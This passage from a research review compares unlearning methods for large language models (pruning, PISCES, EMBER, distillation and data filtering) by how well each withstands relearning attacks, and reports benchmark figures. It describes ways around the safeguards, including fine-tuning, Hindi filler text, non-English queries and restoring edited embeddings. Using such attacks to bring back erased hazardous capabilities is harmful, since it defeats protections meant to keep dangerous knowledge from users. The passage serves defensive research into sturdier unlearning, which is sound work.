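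In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to individual weights. During fine-tuning, the update to a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. If that activation is near zero on harmless text, training on such text barely changes the weight. Their method, Forget–Retain Pruning, therefore deletes weights that matter much more on the forget set than on the retain set.

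They tried it on the cybersecurity knowledge of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which originally scores 58.3%. Pruning lowered the score to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set left it at 41.7%. RMU had lowered the score less, to 47.9%, and the same attack raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss. But pruning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and 42.9% is still far above guessing. The argument is also weaker when the attacker has hazardous text, because that text activates the affected parts of the network again. ELM could apply the same principle by updating only weights that are rarely used for harmless biology, if enough such weights exist.

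The simplest change would be to keep ELM's losses and replace the optimiser, the rule that turns a loss into weight updates. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low after small disturbances. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it helped inconsistently and often reduced general ability. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead update all the entries of a weight matrix jointly, and report that relearning then recovers less of the erased knowledge. Their method works with several kinds of unlearning loss, so ELM's would be reasonable to try.

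### Editing the parameters that encode a concept

In fine-tuning, the training process determines which weights change. Editing methods instead search for the parts of the network that represent a concept, then alter them directly. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called PISCES.

An MLP layer adds together thousands of stored vectors, in amounts that depend on the text. One vector may mix several concepts, so PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a vector into more specific features. The researchers find the features for a concept by checking which words each feature makes more or less likely, then check their selection by hand. They reverse those features in the stored vectors that express them most strongly and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

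They compared PISCES with ELM and RMU on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium. They tried 100 settings of each method for every concept and model, so ELM's scores don't depend on a single bad choice of settings. For the relearning attack, they fine-tuned the models on text about the concept after removing every passage that answered a test question. The models answered in their own words, and another model graded the answers. The first three columns show scores as a percentage of the original model's.

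| Model and method | After erasure | After relearning | Similar subjects, after erasure | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 53.9 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 103.1 | 71.1 | 104% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 86.7 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 63% |

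This is the most direct result on whether ELM relearns from text without the answers, and ELM does badly. The test is less strict than one that holds out facts, because one passage about Harry Potter can help a model guess facts from another. But all the methods had the same advantage, and PISCES regained far less. The gaps of 34 and 38 points between PISCES and ELM are well outside the margins of error.

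Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave ELM one Wikipedia article per concept, much less text than the 5,000 passages Gandikota and colleagues used for hazardous biology in the original tests. A larger and more varied forget set might have made the change harder to reverse. The result is therefore better evidence of ELM's general weakness to relearning than of the exact fraction of biology knowledge that would return.

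PISCES's advantage may also depend on the type of question. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) left PISCES out of the main comparison in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* because it performed poorly on multiple-choice questions. They attribute this to its focus on suppressing free-form answers. Two of them had worked on PISCES, so they are unlikely to have misused it. A model that can't write an answer but can still recognise it has kept some of the knowledge, and WMDP would probably detect that knowledge.

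Applying PISCES takes about a fifth as much computation as ELM on Gemma and a tenth as much on Llama. Those figures exclude training the autoencoders, which takes a lot of computation if nobody has published them for the model. The method also needs features that closely match the concept. It worked well for golf and baseball but worse for uranium, where it lacked precise features. Hazardous biology would be harder still, because it is a large collection of facts expressed in the vocabulary of ordinary biology.

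Before a language model's first layer, an embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. Most unlearning methods don't change this table, even though the entry for "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter. In the later paper, Suslik and colleagues suggest that these unchanged entries help a model relearn an erased concept, and their method, EMBER, edits them.

EMBER describes each embedding as a sum of shared directions plus a remainder. It picks the directions that occur mainly in tokens from texts about the concept, has a language model check the choice, and subtracts them:

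new embedding = old embedding − δ × (the part along the concept's directions)

Setting δ = 1 removes exactly the part the method found, and larger values often erase more. The entry for "Harry" keeps its other components, so an edited Gemma model could still describe Prince Harry but didn't recognise Harry Potter.

The researchers tested EMBER on 18 everyday concepts with multiple-choice questions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which originally scored 84.4%, accuracy after relearning fell as follows:

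- RMU: 70% without EMBER and 47% with it
- CRISP, which suppresses autoencoder features through fine-tuning: 76% without EMBER and 52% with it.

Combining EMBER with a direct edit of the MLP layers, based on similar principles, gave the most stable result, with accuracy of 29% after unlearning and 35% after relearning. Adding noise of matching size to the same embeddings, with no relearning attack, left the original Llama model at 77% accuracy, while EMBER alone brought it to 46%. EMBER's effect therefore depends on the direction in which it changes the embeddings, as well as on which words' embeddings it changes.

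EMBER changed at most 174 of Llama's tokens for any concept, but those words can become unusable. After EMBER erased Valentine's Day, the model could describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The edits also apply only to English tokens, so a question in another language might get around them. In models that use the same table to read and write words, EMBER edits only the reading copy, so an attacker could restore it from the writing copy.

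ELM and EMBER would be easy to combine because they change different weights. On Zephyr-7B, ELM trains only layers 4 to 7 and leaves the embedding table unchanged. However, the main comparison by Suslik and colleagues doesn't include ELM or WMDP, and hazardous biology is a poor fit for embedding edits because it has few distinctive words like "Hogwarts". Editing the embeddings of common virology terms would also make the model worse at harmless virology.

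### Training another network to copy the behaviour

All these methods try to damage or block hazardous knowledge in a network that already has it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead transfer the unlearned behaviour to a different network through distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student learns the teacher's behaviour without inheriting the weights that still hold the knowledge.

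They first trained a knowledgeable model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is a perfect target for unlearning. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the capability back. So even if ELM's novice target matched an ignorant model's predictions exactly, training towards it could leave the knowledge in place. A better target wouldn't solve this, because ELM starts from a network that already has the knowledge.

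Distillation from scratch takes a lot of computing because the student must learn everything else again. UNDO reduces the computing by adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then training the noisy copy to match the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. On small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO's strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. UNDO also improved resistance on WMDP.

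Distillation is better suited to ELM than to RMU. ELM trains a model to match altered next-word probabilities, which are also what a student learns from, and the model's answers stay reasonably fluent. RMU trains a model by scrambling its activations, so a student that copied its outputs would learn to write gibberish on hazardous subjects. A developer could skip the separate unlearning step and train the noised copy on ELM's altered probabilities for hazardous passages and the original model's predictions for everything else.

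ELM's flaws could still pass to the student through the teacher's outputs:

- **The suppression has gaps.** An ELM model answers many hazardous questions correctly when Hindi filler comes first. If the distillation texts contain hazardous material in positions where the suppression fails, the teacher will pass on the expert's predictions. The developer would need to filter those texts or test the teacher on long and mixed inputs first.
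- **The target can overshoot.** ELM may push the correct term far below the probability that an ignorant writer would give it. A student that learns to avoid one particular word has learned something about the answer. A weaker setting of η, closer to a real novice's predictions, might therefore make a better teacher even if it leaves the teacher's own score higher.

Neither risk seems serious enough to rule out the combination. A test would apply the same attack to the ELM teacher and the distilled student. Distillation would have helped if the student started with a similar biology score but recovered much less of the lost score under attack.

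### Leaving the hazardous texts out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data before training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The models also resisted far more training than any unlearned model in the earlier comparisons. They remained substantially resistant to attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers describe this as more than ten times the resistance of existing defences applied after training. Che and colleagues restored the full score of their ELM model with attacks of at most 50 fine-tuning steps.

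An attacker who fine-tunes an ELM model only has to recover knowledge that the weights already contain. A model trained on filtered data contains little of that knowledge, so the attacker must find a large collection of hazardous text and teach the model the subject. This partly answers the objection in the WMDP paper that an attacker can put filtered material back by fine-tuning. That is possible in principle, but it takes much more text and computing than reversing an unlearning method does.

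O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. A model with good general reasoning can understand a paper it has never seen. Filtering also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, so a developer who later finds a gap in the filter would have to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning.

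ELM could be a useful second layer because it trains a model to continue even a hazardous passage in its context as a novice would, but it may be hard to apply to a well-filtered model. ELM computes its target from the difference between the model's own novice and expert predictions. A well-filtered model lacks the expert knowledge, so the two sets of predictions would differ mainly in style. The developer might have to take the target from an unfiltered model, and then check that training towards it didn't teach the filtered model anything new.

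Filtered models may be more useful for testing ELM, because each can serve as the comparison that Zephyr-7B lacks: a model that was never taught the hazardous material. Researchers could apply ELM to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, then fine-tune both models on the same harmless text. If only the ELM model's biology score rose, the text could not have supplied the answers, and the difference would measure how much knowledge ELM had left in the model.
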